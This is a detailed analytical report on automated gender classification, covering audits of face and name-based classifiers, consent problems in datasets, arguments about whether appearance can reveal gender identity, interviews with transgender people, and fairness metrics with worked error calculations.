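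Ricanek told journalists that the team had tried to contact the people in the videos, had shared only links to the videos, and had stopped sharing those links in 2014. Keyes and Austin (2022), in *Feeling fixes*, checked this account through a public records request and obtained about 90 emails. In one from 2015, a team member told another researcher that they had compiled the videos without the subjects' written consent. The university had not thought the project needed review by its ethics board.

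The emails contained 16 requests for the data from 15 institutions in seven countries, and the team had approved all of them. Some recipients had apparently passed the data on. In April 2021, Keyes and Austin could still open an online folder of complete videos without a password. Every video whose licence they could identify was under YouTube's standard one, which did not allow redistribution elsewhere.

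Ricanek later admitted to VentureBeat that not everyone had consented. The Verge's headline implied that his team had used the data for training, but he denied this and said the data included too few people to build a face recognition system. Keyes and Austin put the collection at more than a million images, while AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* puts it at about 10,000.

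Almost a decade later, Keyes and Austin could still reconstruct 29 of the videos and their contributors' profiles. In 17 cases they found a name, an email address or another social media account. They wrote to seven people to tell them about the dataset, and none replied. Removing usernames may therefore give little protection if the pictures still circulate.

### Scholars' names and their own answers

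A survey avoids many of these problems, because researchers can ask people about their gender and tell them what the answer is for. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, used a survey to audit software that guesses gender from names. They emailed 139,882 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (14%) took part. The survey asked for each person's current gender, offering "man", "woman", "non-binary" and a space for another description, and asked separately whether the person was transgender.

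The researchers ran the names on the authors' publications through four tools and compared the results with the survey responses. They focused on genderize.io, the most popular tool, which had an overall error rate of 4.6%. The lowest error rate among the four tools was 4.4%.

| Group | Error rate with genderize.io |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
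| Non-binary people | 100% |

Women were 3.5 times as likely as men to be mislabeled. Given the overall error rate, this implies error rates of roughly 7% for women and 2% for men.

As in the Instagram study, the 100% error rate for non-binary people follows from the tool's design. They were less than 1% of the people classified but accounted for about a sixth of errors. The paper gives their number as 139 in the text and 150 in a chart.

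The figure for transgender people mostly reflects errors on non-binary people, who made up about half of the transgender respondents but 92% of those the tool misgendered. The percentages imply that it mislabelled only about one in ten of the trans men and trans women. That estimate is imprecise because the group had fewer than 50 people, but it is well below the 29.5% average error for trans men's photographs on Instagram. One likely reason is that many people choose a new first name that signals their gender when they transition.

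The errors for Chinese women have a different cause. Name-based tools return the more common gender for a name, so if 77% of people called Leslie are women, a tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. English-language databases convert Chinese names to the Latin alphabet, which can erase the difference between a man's name and a woman's. In an example from Lockhart and colleagues, a masculine name and a feminine name both become "Wei Zhang". More records of people called Wei would not help, because the converted name no longer indicates gender.

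Such errors can distort research as well as misgender individuals. A study that used the tool to test whether journals discriminate against women with East Asian names would count almost half of the Chinese women as men. Applying the same correction to all Asian names would not fix this, because the tool made far fewer errors on Japanese and Indian names than on Chinese and Vietnamese ones.

Because the response rate was low, the overall error rate may not hold for all social scientists, but Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups to be more reliable. They also left out names for which a tool gave no answer, which probably makes the tools look better than they are. Raising the minimum confidence to 99% did not remove the large differences between groups.

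Researchers who infer the reference gender themselves can end up excluding the hardest cases from the test. *Inferring gender from first names* compared three tools on cancer trial authors, but its researchers could not determine the gender of 18.1% of these authors. Hyphenated Asian names made up 43.8% of the undetermined group and only 3.8% of the rest. The researchers therefore describe their results as a likely best case.

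### Newer systems

The closest recent equivalent for images is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, including Scheuerman, built it at Sony AI and described it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured agreed to this use of their photographs, were paid, and can withdraw at any time and keep the money. The images alone cost almost $308,500, and checking, legal services and the data platform cost around $450,000 more.

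FHIBE records participants' self-reported pronouns, in six categories, but not their gender identity. Xiang and colleagues chose pronouns because people usually share them more openly than their gender identity, which can be sensitive, especially for minorities. But a trans woman and a cisgender woman may both use "she", so auditors can't use the data to tell whether software makes more errors on one than on the other.

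The researchers used FHIBE to test two older vision-language models. CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, often misgendered people whose hairstyles did not fit gender stereotypes, such as people with long hair who use "he". It also chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, was about five times as likely to misgender people who use "she" as people who use "he".

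No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a vision-language model's errors against the self-reported gender identities of transgender and non-binary people. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) used 220 photographs divided by perceived binary gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used generated figures, which have no gender identity to report.

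*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) used pictures of people at work, labelled by perceived binary gender, and a set of captioned photographs from which the researchers removed anyone without a clear gender label. Removing them makes scoring easier but excludes many of the people most at risk of being misgendered. In July 2025, Quaresmini and Zanotti still took their figures for transgender people from the 2019 Instagram results.

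There is apparently no comparable audit of voice systems, though there is testimony about them. *Exploring Gender Bias in AI for Personalized Medicine* reports on focus groups with transgender people. One participant, a trans woman who had practised making her voice more feminine, said that voice recognition software had identified her as a boy. Others discussed an app with a stripe that turned pink or blue as they spoke. These accounts are evidence that such errors happen, but estimating how often would require recordings from many speakers who had stated their own gender.

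## What counts as a correct answer, and whether appearance can supply it

Gender Shades compared software labels with annotators' impressions, while Scheuerman and colleagues compared them with Instagram users' hashtags. The same label can be correct in one kind of test and wrong in the other. Suppose a service gives the three labels in this table, and officials recorded both the trans man and the non-binary person as female at birth.

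| Person and label | Judged by sex recorded at birth | Judged by gender identity | Judged by the gender strangers perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans man, labelled "female" | Correct | Wrong | Depends on whether they see a man or a woman |
| Non-binary person, labelled "female" | Correct | Wrong, as "male" would be | Depends on the viewer |
| Cisgender woman with short hair, labelled "male" | Wrong | Wrong | Usually wrong, but correct for anyone who takes her for a man |

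Auditors would count one error among the three labels if they judged by sex recorded at birth and three if they judged by gender identity. If they judged by strangers' perceptions, the count could be anywhere from none to three.

For most cisgender people the three targets coincide, so an audit of their photographs gives much the same result whichever target the auditors choose. If a service labels a darker-skinned cisgender woman "male" when everyone sees her as a woman, the label is wrong under all three targets. The choice matters most for transgender people and for anyone whose gender strangers often misread.

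Sex can itself mean more than one thing, including the sex recorded at birth and a person's current physical characteristics. For example, a trans man who takes testosterone may grow a beard, so his current characteristics can differ from those his birth record was based on.

### Choosing what to measure

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies two concepts from the social sciences to such problems. A construct is an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from something they can, such as income. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measurements capture what they are supposed to capture. A measure can be perfectly consistent and still have poor validity. For example, researchers who judge socioeconomic status by income alone will place a wealthy artist with a low income too low every time.

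Even height involves choices. Shoes and hair don't normally count, but they may matter to someone designing a workspace, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may be more relevant than standing height. The right target therefore depends on the purpose. Once researchers have chosen one, they can write each measurement as:

measured height = true height + error

If errors in measuring height are random and average zero, the mean of many measurements will approach the true height. But if everyone keeps their shoes on, the mean will approach their height in shoes, however many measurements the researchers take. Similarly, running a gender classifier on a hundred pictures of one person would even out the effects of odd lighting and camera angles, and give a steadier estimate of how the software usually classifies that person. But any difference between the person's appearance and their gender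 identity would remain.

The same evidence can count for or against a classifier, depending on what it is meant to predict. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a warning sign when a measurement follows something other than the construct it is meant to capture. IBM's 2018 classifier made more errors on women with short hair. This was a defect if the classifier was meant to predict sex or gender identity, because a haircut changes neither. But hair length could be a reasonable cue if the aim was to predict how strangers perceive a person's gender, since people use it too.

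Agreement between classifiers is weak evidence that they are correct. Jacobs and Wallach warn against validating one measure by comparing it with others that have not been properly validated themselves. Their example is scores for the risk of reoffending, which may agree because they all treat arrests as a substitute for crimes. Two gender classifiers may likewise agree because annotators labelled both sets of training photographs by appearance. But when Scheuerman and colleagues submitted a photograph of a man in drag, IBM's service labelled it female and Microsoft's labelled it male. Nobody can say which service was wrong without knowing what each company meant to measure.

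When people understand a construct in conflicting ways, Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state which understanding they are using. Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that companies selling gender classification have typically not said whether they mean sex or gender identity. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) cites inferred demographic attributes as a case where the distinction between a construct and its measurement is obscured.

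An undated page from Kairos, one of the companies in the 2018 retest, shows how this happens. It explains "gender detection" by the effects of testosterone on the brow, nose and jaw, which suggests that the software is meant to detect sex. It then says that an angry expression can make an androgynous face look male regardless of the person's "actual gender", without defining that term. It says only that the gender in the training photographs "was given". Kairos advertises 92% accuracy for one product, but a customer can't tell from the page what standard the answers were checked against.

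Amazon now warns against using Rekognition's labels to determine gender identity. This rules out identity as the standard for a correct label, but leaves open whose impression of a person's appearance the label should match.

### The argument that appearance cannot reveal gender

For Quaresmini and Zanotti, gender depends on how people perceive themselves, so someone who perceives herself as a woman is a woman. Her hair, clothes and facial features may lead others to the same conclusion, but they don't make it true. A system that works only from faces therefore has no access to the gender it is supposed to report.

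High average accuracy does not overcome this difficulty. In a population where 99% of people are cisgender and the other 1% are transgender, software that correctly labelled everyone with their sex recorded at birth would match gender identity for 99% of people and be wrong for all the others. That figure reflects the share of cisgender people in the population and doesn't show that the software can detect gender identity where it differs from sex recorded at birth.

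Adding categories would not solve the problem for everyone either. Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish people whom a system has put in the wrong category from people who reject such categories altogether. A better label could correct the mistake for the first group, but no label would be right for people who reject them all.

Keyes makes a broader argument about authority as well as accuracy. Being transgender means having a gender that other people did not assign, so for Keyes it shows that "self-knowledge, not external assignation" comes first in defining gender. Gender classification software reverses this order by assigning a gender without the person's input. Some developers have included more transgender people in their training data, but their systems still assign gender from the outside. Keyes therefore considers a trans-inclusive version a contradiction in terms and advises designers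 not to build or deploy the technology.

Keyes also considers the objection that every algorithm makes mistakes and that transgender people are a small part of the population. Keyes replies that errors concentrated on one group amount to discrimination, especially when people in that group are already treated as exceptions almost everywhere else.

Campaigners have made similar arguments. The digital rights organisation Access Now says in *What is automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation?* that the technology "can never recognize gender" and can only predict it. The non-governmental organisation GATE objects in *Submission Gender Equality the Digital Space and the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that systems with only male and female categories cannot reflect "self-held gender identity". Quaresmini and Zanotti are less absolute than Keyes and do not argue for a ban, which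 they doubt would be easy to achieve. They propose letting users correct the software's answer instead.

Appearance may still be evidence of gender identity, even if identity itself is invisible. Doctors infer diseases from symptoms, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. The services in the Instagram audit matched the tags on about 98% of the photographs labelled #man or #woman. That may be good enough for a shop that wants a rough estimate of how many of its customers are women. Access Now's distinction between recognising and predicting would also apply to many statistical tools that people find useful.

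This reply refutes the claim that inference can never provide any information about gender. It doesn't work for non-binary people, because the usual two labels exclude them and they don't share a particular look. It also doesn't answer Keyes's objection to assigning people a gender without asking them, which would apply even to software that was always right.

### The argument that the systems classify sex

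Some commentators agree that software cannot detect gender identity but do not consider this a flaw. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that such systems rely on "measurements of physical features, not mental content". It says that the label that software assigns to a face has no bearing on whether the person's belief about their own gender is true, and points out that male and female faces differ in structure.

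The conservative news site The College Fix took a firmer position in *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, its response to the Instagram audit. It defined people's sex as "the immutable characteristics that make them male or female" and said that these were reflected in how their faces are constructed. It described gender identity as "an inner condition that cannot necessarily be determined visually". The site saw no clear way for companies to design software that didn't rely on features commonly associated with one sex or the other.

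On this view, someone who complains that a classifier got their gender identity wrong has misunderstood what it measures. The argument has some force because male and female faces differ on average, and many of the papers Keyes reviewed described the task in physical terms. This view would also give auditors a reference label they could check against birth records.

The Instagram results do not show software recognising sex in The College Fix's sense. An accurate classifier of sex recorded at birth would have labelled nearly all the people tagged #transman female and nearly all those tagged #transwoman male, assuming their sex was recorded that way. The four services did so for only 17% to 24% of the 700 photographs. The College Fix also contradicted its own headline by reporting that the services had wrongly categorised about 30% of trans men, which means that they labelled the other 70%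 male.

Even in photographs taken before facial surgery, neural networks labelled only about half of trans women male, which is no better than chance. Software might still match sex recorded at birth more often among transgender people who have not changed their appearance than among those who have.

A defender could reply that the systems classify apparent sex, which hormones, surgery and make-up can change. This fits the results much better, and it resembles Amazon's description of its product. But whether an answer is correct then depends on how a face looks to somebody, which a birth record cannot show. The defence also works only where a customer needs to know how someone looks. Berlin's discounted ticket was for women, and a machine that classified apparent sex could refuse it to a woman entitled to buy one.

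The Cato Institute's argument also implies that if a label doesn't indicate how a person understands their own gender, customers should not store it as that person's gender or use it to choose a pronoun. No version of the argument excuses commercial services' errors on darker-skinned women, since most of those errors presumably got the women's sex wrong as well.

### The case for measuring perceived gender

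People often treat others according to their perceived gender, whether or not the perception is correct. An employer may reject an applicant because she looks like a woman, and a researcher studying that kind of discrimination needs to know how the employer perceived her gender. A researcher studying how often women appear in image search results also needs to know how viewers perceive the gender of the people pictured, because most viewers know only how those people look.

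Scheuerman and colleagues criticize gender classification but accept that gender labels can help reduce gender bias and that leaving them out of datasets can entrench it. The Gender Shades auditors, for example, could not have shown that the services worked badly for darker-skinned women without first deciding which of the politicians in their dataset were women.

Computer-generated images are the simplest case because the people in them have no gender identity for a label to contradict. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, to label generated people as "female", "male" or "unclear/cannot tell". When the researchers tried adding "nonbinary" as an option, the model gave that label to 332 of the 5,675,715 marked image areas that contained a person, or about 6 in every 100,000.

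They had also excluded 302,829 images in which the model found nobody with a clearly recognisable gender. They wondered whether these included people whom viewers would perceive as non-binary, but in the sample they inspected, they instead found people who were hidden, blurred or very small, along with infants, isolated body parts and nonhuman creatures.

Perceived gender is a limited target because viewers can't reliably recognise non-binary people by sight. A count based on perception will find hardly any, even if the photographs show many real non-binary people. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) faced the same difficulty in testing a method for making small selections of images more diverse. It mostly counted women and men, but called the binary treatment of gender "unnecessarily and problematically restrictive".

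Software may also measure perceived gender poorly, even when that is the chosen target. The Gender Shades reference labels recorded perceived gender, so we can use the audit's error rates to work out how relying on IBM's 2017 service would have affected a study of representation. Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of women and men in both its lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups.

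| | Women labelled "woman" | Men labelled "woman" | Apparent share of women | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned people | 92.9% | 0.3% | 46.6% | 50% |
| Darker-skinned people | 65.3% | 12.0% | 38.7% | 50% |

The researcher would conclude that darker-skinned women were far less represented than lighter-skinned women, even though the collection was balanced. Better software would reduce this distortion, but the researcher would still have to check its labels against those of human viewers for each group.

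An employer, online annotators and members of someone's own community may perceive the same person's gender differently, so a study of employers' discrimination needs labels from people who judge applicants as employers do. Labels on photographs of real people still assign them a gender without their consent. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on information systems, notes that transgender and gender non-conforming people experience this as a harm in itself.

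Perceived gender is therefore easiest to defend as a target when the goal is overall statistics, provided that researchers call it perceived gender and say who judged it. Those statistics do not justify deciding which changing room someone may enter.

### Interviews with 13 transgender people

In a study published in 2018, Hamidi and colleagues asked 13 transgender people, some of them non-binary, what they thought of automated gender classification. They recruited mainly by distributing an online survey in Facebook groups, and also put up fliers in community centres to reach a wider range of people by race and income. They found three participants, who worked in technology, through personal contacts, because they thought people with technical expertise might have different attitudes. Six of the 13 described themselves simply as white, and four as Black or of mixed Black heritage.

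The telephone interviews averaged about 85 minutes. The researchers described possible uses of the software in marketing, security and robots that interact with people, choosing examples that were not obviously good or bad. They also asked participants to imagine future encounters in which the software got their gender right or wrong.

All 13 participants had serious concerns about the assumptions behind the technology, and none could think of a benefit for the people it classified. Several rejected the idea that outward features could reveal gender. One of the technologists, a non-binary person, said that "the very premise is flawed" and that adding more categories would not help. Participants also feared that governments or businesses might use the software to conduct surveillance, keep transgender people out of toilets, or identify them for discrimination.

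They disagreed about whether it would be worse for a machine to misgender them than for a person to do so.

| Compared with misgendering by a person | Participants | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 7 | It adds to what they already face, seems more objective, or is harder to correct |
| About the same | 3 | Machines are subjective too, and people design them |
| Better | 3 | The mistake reflects on the machine or its designers, or has less intention behind it |

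These groups overlapped more than the table suggests. One participant who thought a machine's mistake would hurt less also appears in the paper among those troubled by computers' apparent objectivity. Two people worried they would start judging themselves by the software's standards.

Some participants were cautiously optimistic. One trans woman thought the technology might have potential if designers could prevent its harmful uses, though she considered it too dangerous in the political climate of the time. One technologist said that more inclusive technology could be "empowering" and make transgender people's lives seem more normal to others. Hamidi and colleagues did not necessarily want to eliminate gender recognition. They recommended telling people when a system might assign them a gender, letting them opt out, and letting them define their own gender.

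The interviews are good evidence of what worried these participants and why. They can't show how common such views are among transgender people, because the sample was small and self-selected. More importantly, none of the participants had experienced being gendered by such a system, so they were predicting how they would feel. In *Decoding faces*, Beretta, Voto and Rozera tried to get closer to the real experience with an online survey that used a gender classifier to simulate misgendering and compared it with misgendering by people.

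### Documented and predicted harm

Keyes describes three ways in which the technology could harm transgender people, the most immediate of which arises in places divided by gender, such as toilets. When a camera like the one in NIST's locker-room scenario raises an alert, the operator might ask for identity documents, which can be difficult to change, or order the person to leave. Keyes most fears that the operator would call the police, as people already sometimes do when they object to a transgender person using a toilet. The danger would be greatest for trans women and other transfeminine people of colour, who face more police violence and whose faces the software might be more likely to misclassify.

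The second harm is misgendering itself. Keyes imagines a trans man walking towards an electronic billboard that changes to an advertisement for dresses. Even if he likes dresses, he can infer that the software classified him as a woman.

Keyes calls the third harm erasure. If architects use software with two categories to control access to a building's toilets, they have a reason to provide only two kinds, and a non-binary person might be unable to use either. Social media researchers who rely on such software cannot study non-binary people, and may come to design their research as if everyone were a man or a woman. Keyes, who is transgender, says that the paper does not represent "the trans view" of the technology.

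There is good evidence that commercial services have misclassified transgender people, and that misgendering by other people is common and distressing. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a survey in which 59% of non-binary participants said that others misgendered them every day, as did 25% of trans participants who identified as men or women. They also cite research linking misgendering to depression and other harm to mental health. It is reasonable to predict that misgendering by software could have similar effects, but the interviews suggest that people would react to it in different ways, and research on misgendering by people cannot show how large the effect would be.

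The real incidents that critics mention often involve technologies other than automated gender classification. In *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems*, Pennisi describes how Uber suspended a driver's account in 2018 because its software could not match her selfie with an earlier photograph after her appearance had changed during transition. She lost access to her work because of a face recognition error, which the software could make without assigning her a gender. Pennisi also describes an airport body scanner that reported a "gonadal anomaly" when scanning a transgender passenger. This is closer to gender classification because it involved expectations about male and female bodies, but the scanner did not infer gender from a face.

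Other examples are warnings about what might happen. The University of Colorado Boulder press release on the Instagram audit quotes concerns that a dating app could set up a dangerous meeting by getting someone's gender wrong, or that a mismatch with identity documents could cause trouble at an airport. The dating example is plausible because Kairos suggested that developers use its software to sort dating app photographs by gender, but this suggestion doesn't show that such use has hurt anyone.

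Keyes's later essay for general readers, *The Body Instrumental*, opens with Berlin's discounted tickets and calls the technology "incredibly dangerous". The Berlin campaign is weak evidence for this, since women could buy the same ticket at ordinary machines. The danger would be much greater if a landlord, employer or public authority relied on the software and offered no alternative. A later dispute concerned a trans woman's exclusion from Giggle, a women-only app, but a person had excluded her after the software accepted her.

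Harm could be common even though few cases are documented. Someone who walks past an advertising screen may never learn that it classified them, and someone a system refuses may not know why. To measure the harm, researchers would need to study people who have encountered the software in ordinary life and know what label it gave them.

A correct label might also be affirming, as Scheuerman and colleagues suggested in the case of a trans woman with dysphoria. The software wouldn't need to detect gender identity to have this effect, because a person might simply be pleased that their appearance was classified as male or female. But one of the trans women whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a two-category system would favour transgender people who conform to conventional ideas of how men and women look. Even they could not count on consistent labels. When a trans woman wrote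 on Instagram that she had felt dysphoric for several days, every gender classifier in the audit labelled her female, but Microsoft's image-labelling software described her as "woman", "girl" and "man".

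## Fairness metrics for transgender and non-binary people

A fairness metric specifies a quantity that should be equal, or nearly equal, between groups. Researchers developed the best-known metrics for decisions such as lending, in which software predicts whether someone will repay and should do so equally well regardless of the person's gender. Automated gender classification predicts gender itself, so the metrics need some adapting. If a correct answer is one that matches the person's gender identity, the obvious groups to compare are transgender and cisgender people.

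### Three common metrics

Demographic parity requires software to give each output equally often in every group:

P(output = y | group = a) is the same for every group a

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula ignores whether the output is correct. Suppose a test includes 100 each of cisgender women, cisgender men, trans women and trans men. If the software labels every cisgender person correctly and misgenders every trans person, it labels half of the cisgender people and half of the trans people "female", so it satisfies demographic parity.

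Hardt, Price and Srebro made a similar objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Under demographic parity, a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. The metric can also rule out a perfect predictor. If 60% of the trans people in a test were women but only 50% of the cisgender people were, software that labelled everyone correctly would violate demographic parity.

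Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead, which compares people who have the same correct answer:

P(output = k | gender = j, group = a) is the same for every group a, whatever the output k and gender j

They also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, for decisions with one favourable outcome. Among people who would repay a loan, for example, every group should have the same chance of getting one. Neither "female" nor "male" is the favourable label, so a version for gender classification has to cover both:

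P(output = y | gender = y, group = a) is the same for transgender and cisgender people

Recall should be the same for trans women as for cisgender women, and the same for trans men as for cisgender men. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) calls this "diagonal equality" because the correct answers lie on the diagonal of a table of true categories against the classifier's outputs. With only two genders and two labels, it is equivalent to equalised odds.

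The Instagram audit by Scheuerman and colleagues shows how far four commercial services were from meeting this condition in 2019. The table gives the difference in recall between #woman and #transwoman, and between #man and #transman, in percentage points. (Some people tagged #woman or #man may also have been transgender.)

| Service | Gap for women | Gap for men | Average of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
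| Amazon | 8.9 | 33.7 | 21.3 |
| Clarifai | 17.7 | 22.3 | 20.0 |
| IBM | 4.3 | 26.0 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft | 12.9 | 26.6 | 19.7 |

Grazioso and colleagues judge a system by its largest gap, which would make Clarifai's service the fairest of the four. IBM's was the fairest by average gap. An auditor therefore needs to choose which measure to use before seeing the results.

Demographic parity would have hidden most of the problem. On average, the services gave the label "female" to 58.4% of the photographs with either of the two trans hashtags, compared with 50.4% of those tagged #woman or #man. That gap of 8 points is much smaller than the average gap in recall for men, which was 27 points.

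Software can have equal recall for cisgender and trans people without being useful. Hardt and colleagues point out that a system that always gives the same answer satisfies equalised odds. Software that labelled everyone "female" would have 100% recall for both cisgender and trans women and 0% for both cisgender and trans men.

Equal opportunity cannot be assessed for non-binary people because, under the usual definitions, none of them is cisgender, so there is no cisgender group whose recall theirs should match. A service could meet the condition for women and men while mislabelling every non-binary person.

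Many tools and audits leave out non-binary people. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a software package for measuring fairness, accepts only two groups at a time. Its developers say that this reflects standard practice and that there is no clear consensus on how to evaluate more than two. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits language models that assess the urgency of emergency patients. Its main metric is the difference between female and male patients' chances of an urgent rating, which excludes non-binary patients.

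### Small groups in an average

Suppose that a service classifies 99% of people with 98% accuracy and the other 1% with 75% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is:

0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 75% = 97.8%

If the service misclassified everyone in the small group, its overall accuracy would still be 97.0%. An update could even harm the small group while slightly raising overall accuracy, for example if accuracy rose from 98% to 98.3% for the large group and fell from 75% to 50% for the small one.

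Reporting results for transgender and cisgender people separately solves this problem but can hide others. Grazioso and colleagues describe "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system treats groups equally on each single trait but not on combinations of traits. In an extreme case, recall might be 95% for lighter-skinned cisgender people and darker-skinned trans people, and 75% for darker-skinned cisgender people and lighter-skinned trans people. If the four groups were the same size, recall would be 85% for trans people, cisgender people, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people.

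One approach is to check every combination of traits and weight each gap by the size of the group, since results for very small groups are unreliable. But this weighting, like averaging, can hide large gaps in small groups. A 23-point gap affecting 1% of people would count as only 0.23 points.

### When no label is correct

The Instagram audit had seven groups of equal size, three of which (#agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary) had no correct label in a two-label system. Even a system that classified the other four perfectly would have an overall accuracy of only 4/7, or 57.1%. Changing the threshold can't raise this maximum, because it only moves people in those three groups from one wrong label to the other. The four services averaged about 50.5% across all seven groups.

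The ceiling depends on who is in the test:

maximum accuracy = 1 − share of people for whom no label is correct

If 1% of a shop's customers were non-binary, the software would be wrong about all of them but could still be up to 99% accurate overall, so the shopkeeper might not notice.

A two-label system always has zero recall for at least one of the seven groups, so it could have equal recall for all of them only by mislabeling everyone. Because the lowest recall is always zero, the largest gap between groups is simply the recall for the best group. That gap was 100 points for Microsoft's service, which had 100% recall for #woman, and 98.3 points for Clarifai, whose best result was 98.3% for #man. Clarifai would count as slightly fairer by this measure only because it did worse on its best group.

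Auditors can also look only at the recall of the worst-off group, which a developer cannot improve by making the results worse for others. Among the four groups with a possible correct answer, this was 76.0% for Clarifai and 61.7% for Amazon. With all seven groups included, it is zero for every two-label system, because three of the groups have no correct label. The zero helps a customer decide whether to use such a system at all, but auditors can't use it to tell which of two systems makes fewer mistakes on trans men. They therefore need to report the three groups with no correct label separately from the error rates for the other four.

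### Metrics for more than two categories

A system with three labels could in principle classify everyone in a test correctly, but auditors may still use metrics designed for two labels. They often test one category against all the others combined. Suppose a system correctly labels 100 women and 100 men but labels 100 non-binary people "male". If the auditors test only "female" against "not female", all 300 answers count as correct.

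Grazioso and colleagues measured how much testing one category against the rest can distort results. They trained models on two datasets with three possible outcomes, one about people's income and education and the other about whether students graduated, dropped out or remained enrolled. This method usually understated the gaps between groups, by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but sometimes overstated them, by up to 0.16.

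Some of this understatement follows from the definitions, because the researchers' own metric is the largest gap for any category. In the income data, the demographic parity gap between the sexes was 0.32 with all three categories. It was 0.05 when the researchers compared people with low income and low education against everyone else, but 0.32 again when they singled out people with low income and high education. An auditor who tried every category would therefore have found the gap. In the student data, however, every two-way comparison understated the gap in equalised odds. Neither dataset had a non-binary category, so the experiments support the mathematical point but don't show how large the effect would be for gender-diverse groups.

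Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, developed a metric that does include more than two genders. It measures how language models handle 11 sets of pronouns, including "he", "she", "they" and newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". In one of its seven parts, the researchers gave a model the start of a sentence containing pronouns from one set and counted how often its continuation used the same set. They converted the 11 accuracy figures into a score:

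score = 1/(1 + standard deviation/mean)

The standard deviation measures how widely the figures vary. If accuracy is the same for all 11 sets of pronouns, the score is 1. The researchers intended the score to reflect accuracy as well as consistency, but halving every accuracy figure leaves it unchanged, because the standard deviation and the mean both halve. A model that is 20% accurate on every set gets the same score of 1 as a model that is 90% accurate on every set.

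Shan and colleagues used the same formula to compare models' accuracy on mathematics questions that differed only in their pronouns. GPT-2, a small, old model, answered only 2% of the questions correctly. They acknowledge that weak models "fail equally across pronouns", so a good score on these questions can just mean that a model is bad at mathematics.

The formula gives a score of 0.89 when applied to the average Instagram recall figures for the four groups with a possible correct answer, and 0.53 when applied to all seven groups. The difference shows the effect of leaving out non-binary people, but a reader would still need the individual figures to know what caused the drop.

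### How small samples blur the gaps

Audits measure recall on a sample, so the result partly depends on chance. For a recall of p measured on n photographs, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Amazon's 61.7% recall for trans men is based on 350 photographs, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With only 20 photographs, the margin would be about 21 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 83%.

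A small sample may be enough to detect a large gap but not a moderate one. Amazon's 8.9-point gap between #woman and #transwoman has a margin of error of about 3 points. With only 20 photographs of trans women, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to rule out a gap of zero.

Hardt and colleagues assume that the groups are large enough to measure accurately, which is often unrealistic for transgender people. If 1% of a population is transgender, a random sample of 2,000 people will include about 20 of them, and finding 350 would take a sample of about 35,000. Auditors therefore usually have to look for transgender participants specifically, which may produce a less representative group.

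Breaking the results down further makes the samples smaller still. Seven gender groups, six skin types and five age bands make 210 combinations. Even if the 2,450 Instagram photographs had been spread evenly, each combination would have had fewer than 12.

Looking for the worst result among many small groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a system's true recall is 90% for each of ten groups, and auditors test 20 people from each. The chance that at least one group will have a measured recall of 80% or less is about 76%. Auditors who report the worst group's result need to give its margin of error and, ideally, confirm the result by testing new people.

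### Using inferred gender to audit other systems

Gender labels can also distort audits of other software. An auditor checking whether a hiring system favours men may not know the applicants' genders, and may use a classifier to infer them from names or photographs. Any mistakes the classifier makes then affect the measured difference between women and men.

Suppose that there are equal numbers of women and men, and that the hiring system selects 40% of the women and 60% of the men. The classifier mislabels 10% of each group at random. The people it labels as women are then 90% women and 10% men, so their selection rate is:

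0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%

The selection rate for people labelled as men is 58%, so the measured gap is 16 points instead of 20. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, give the general rule:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − α − β)

α is the share of men among people labelled as women, and β is the share of women among people labelled as men. In this example both are 0.1, so the gap shrinks by a fifth. An auditor who knows α and β can recover the true gap by dividing 16 by 0.8.

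The calculation assumes that everyone is a woman or a man, that the classifier labels everyone, and that its mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected. The groups must also be the same size for 10% error rates to make both α and β 0.1. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions fail. In each case, the true selection rates are 40% for women and 60% for men, and the classifier mislabels 10% of each group.

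| Situation | Selected among people labelled women | Selected among people labelled men | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, random errors | 42.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Four men for every woman, random errors | 46.2% | 59.5% | 13.3 points |
| Equal groups, errors related to selection | 34.0% | 66.0% | 32.0 points |

In the last row, the hiring system selects 80% of the women the classifier misclassifies as men, but only 20% of the men misclassified as women. This could happen if both systems responded to the same features, for instance if the hiring system favoured applicants who looked masculine. The audit would then exaggerate the gap between women and men.

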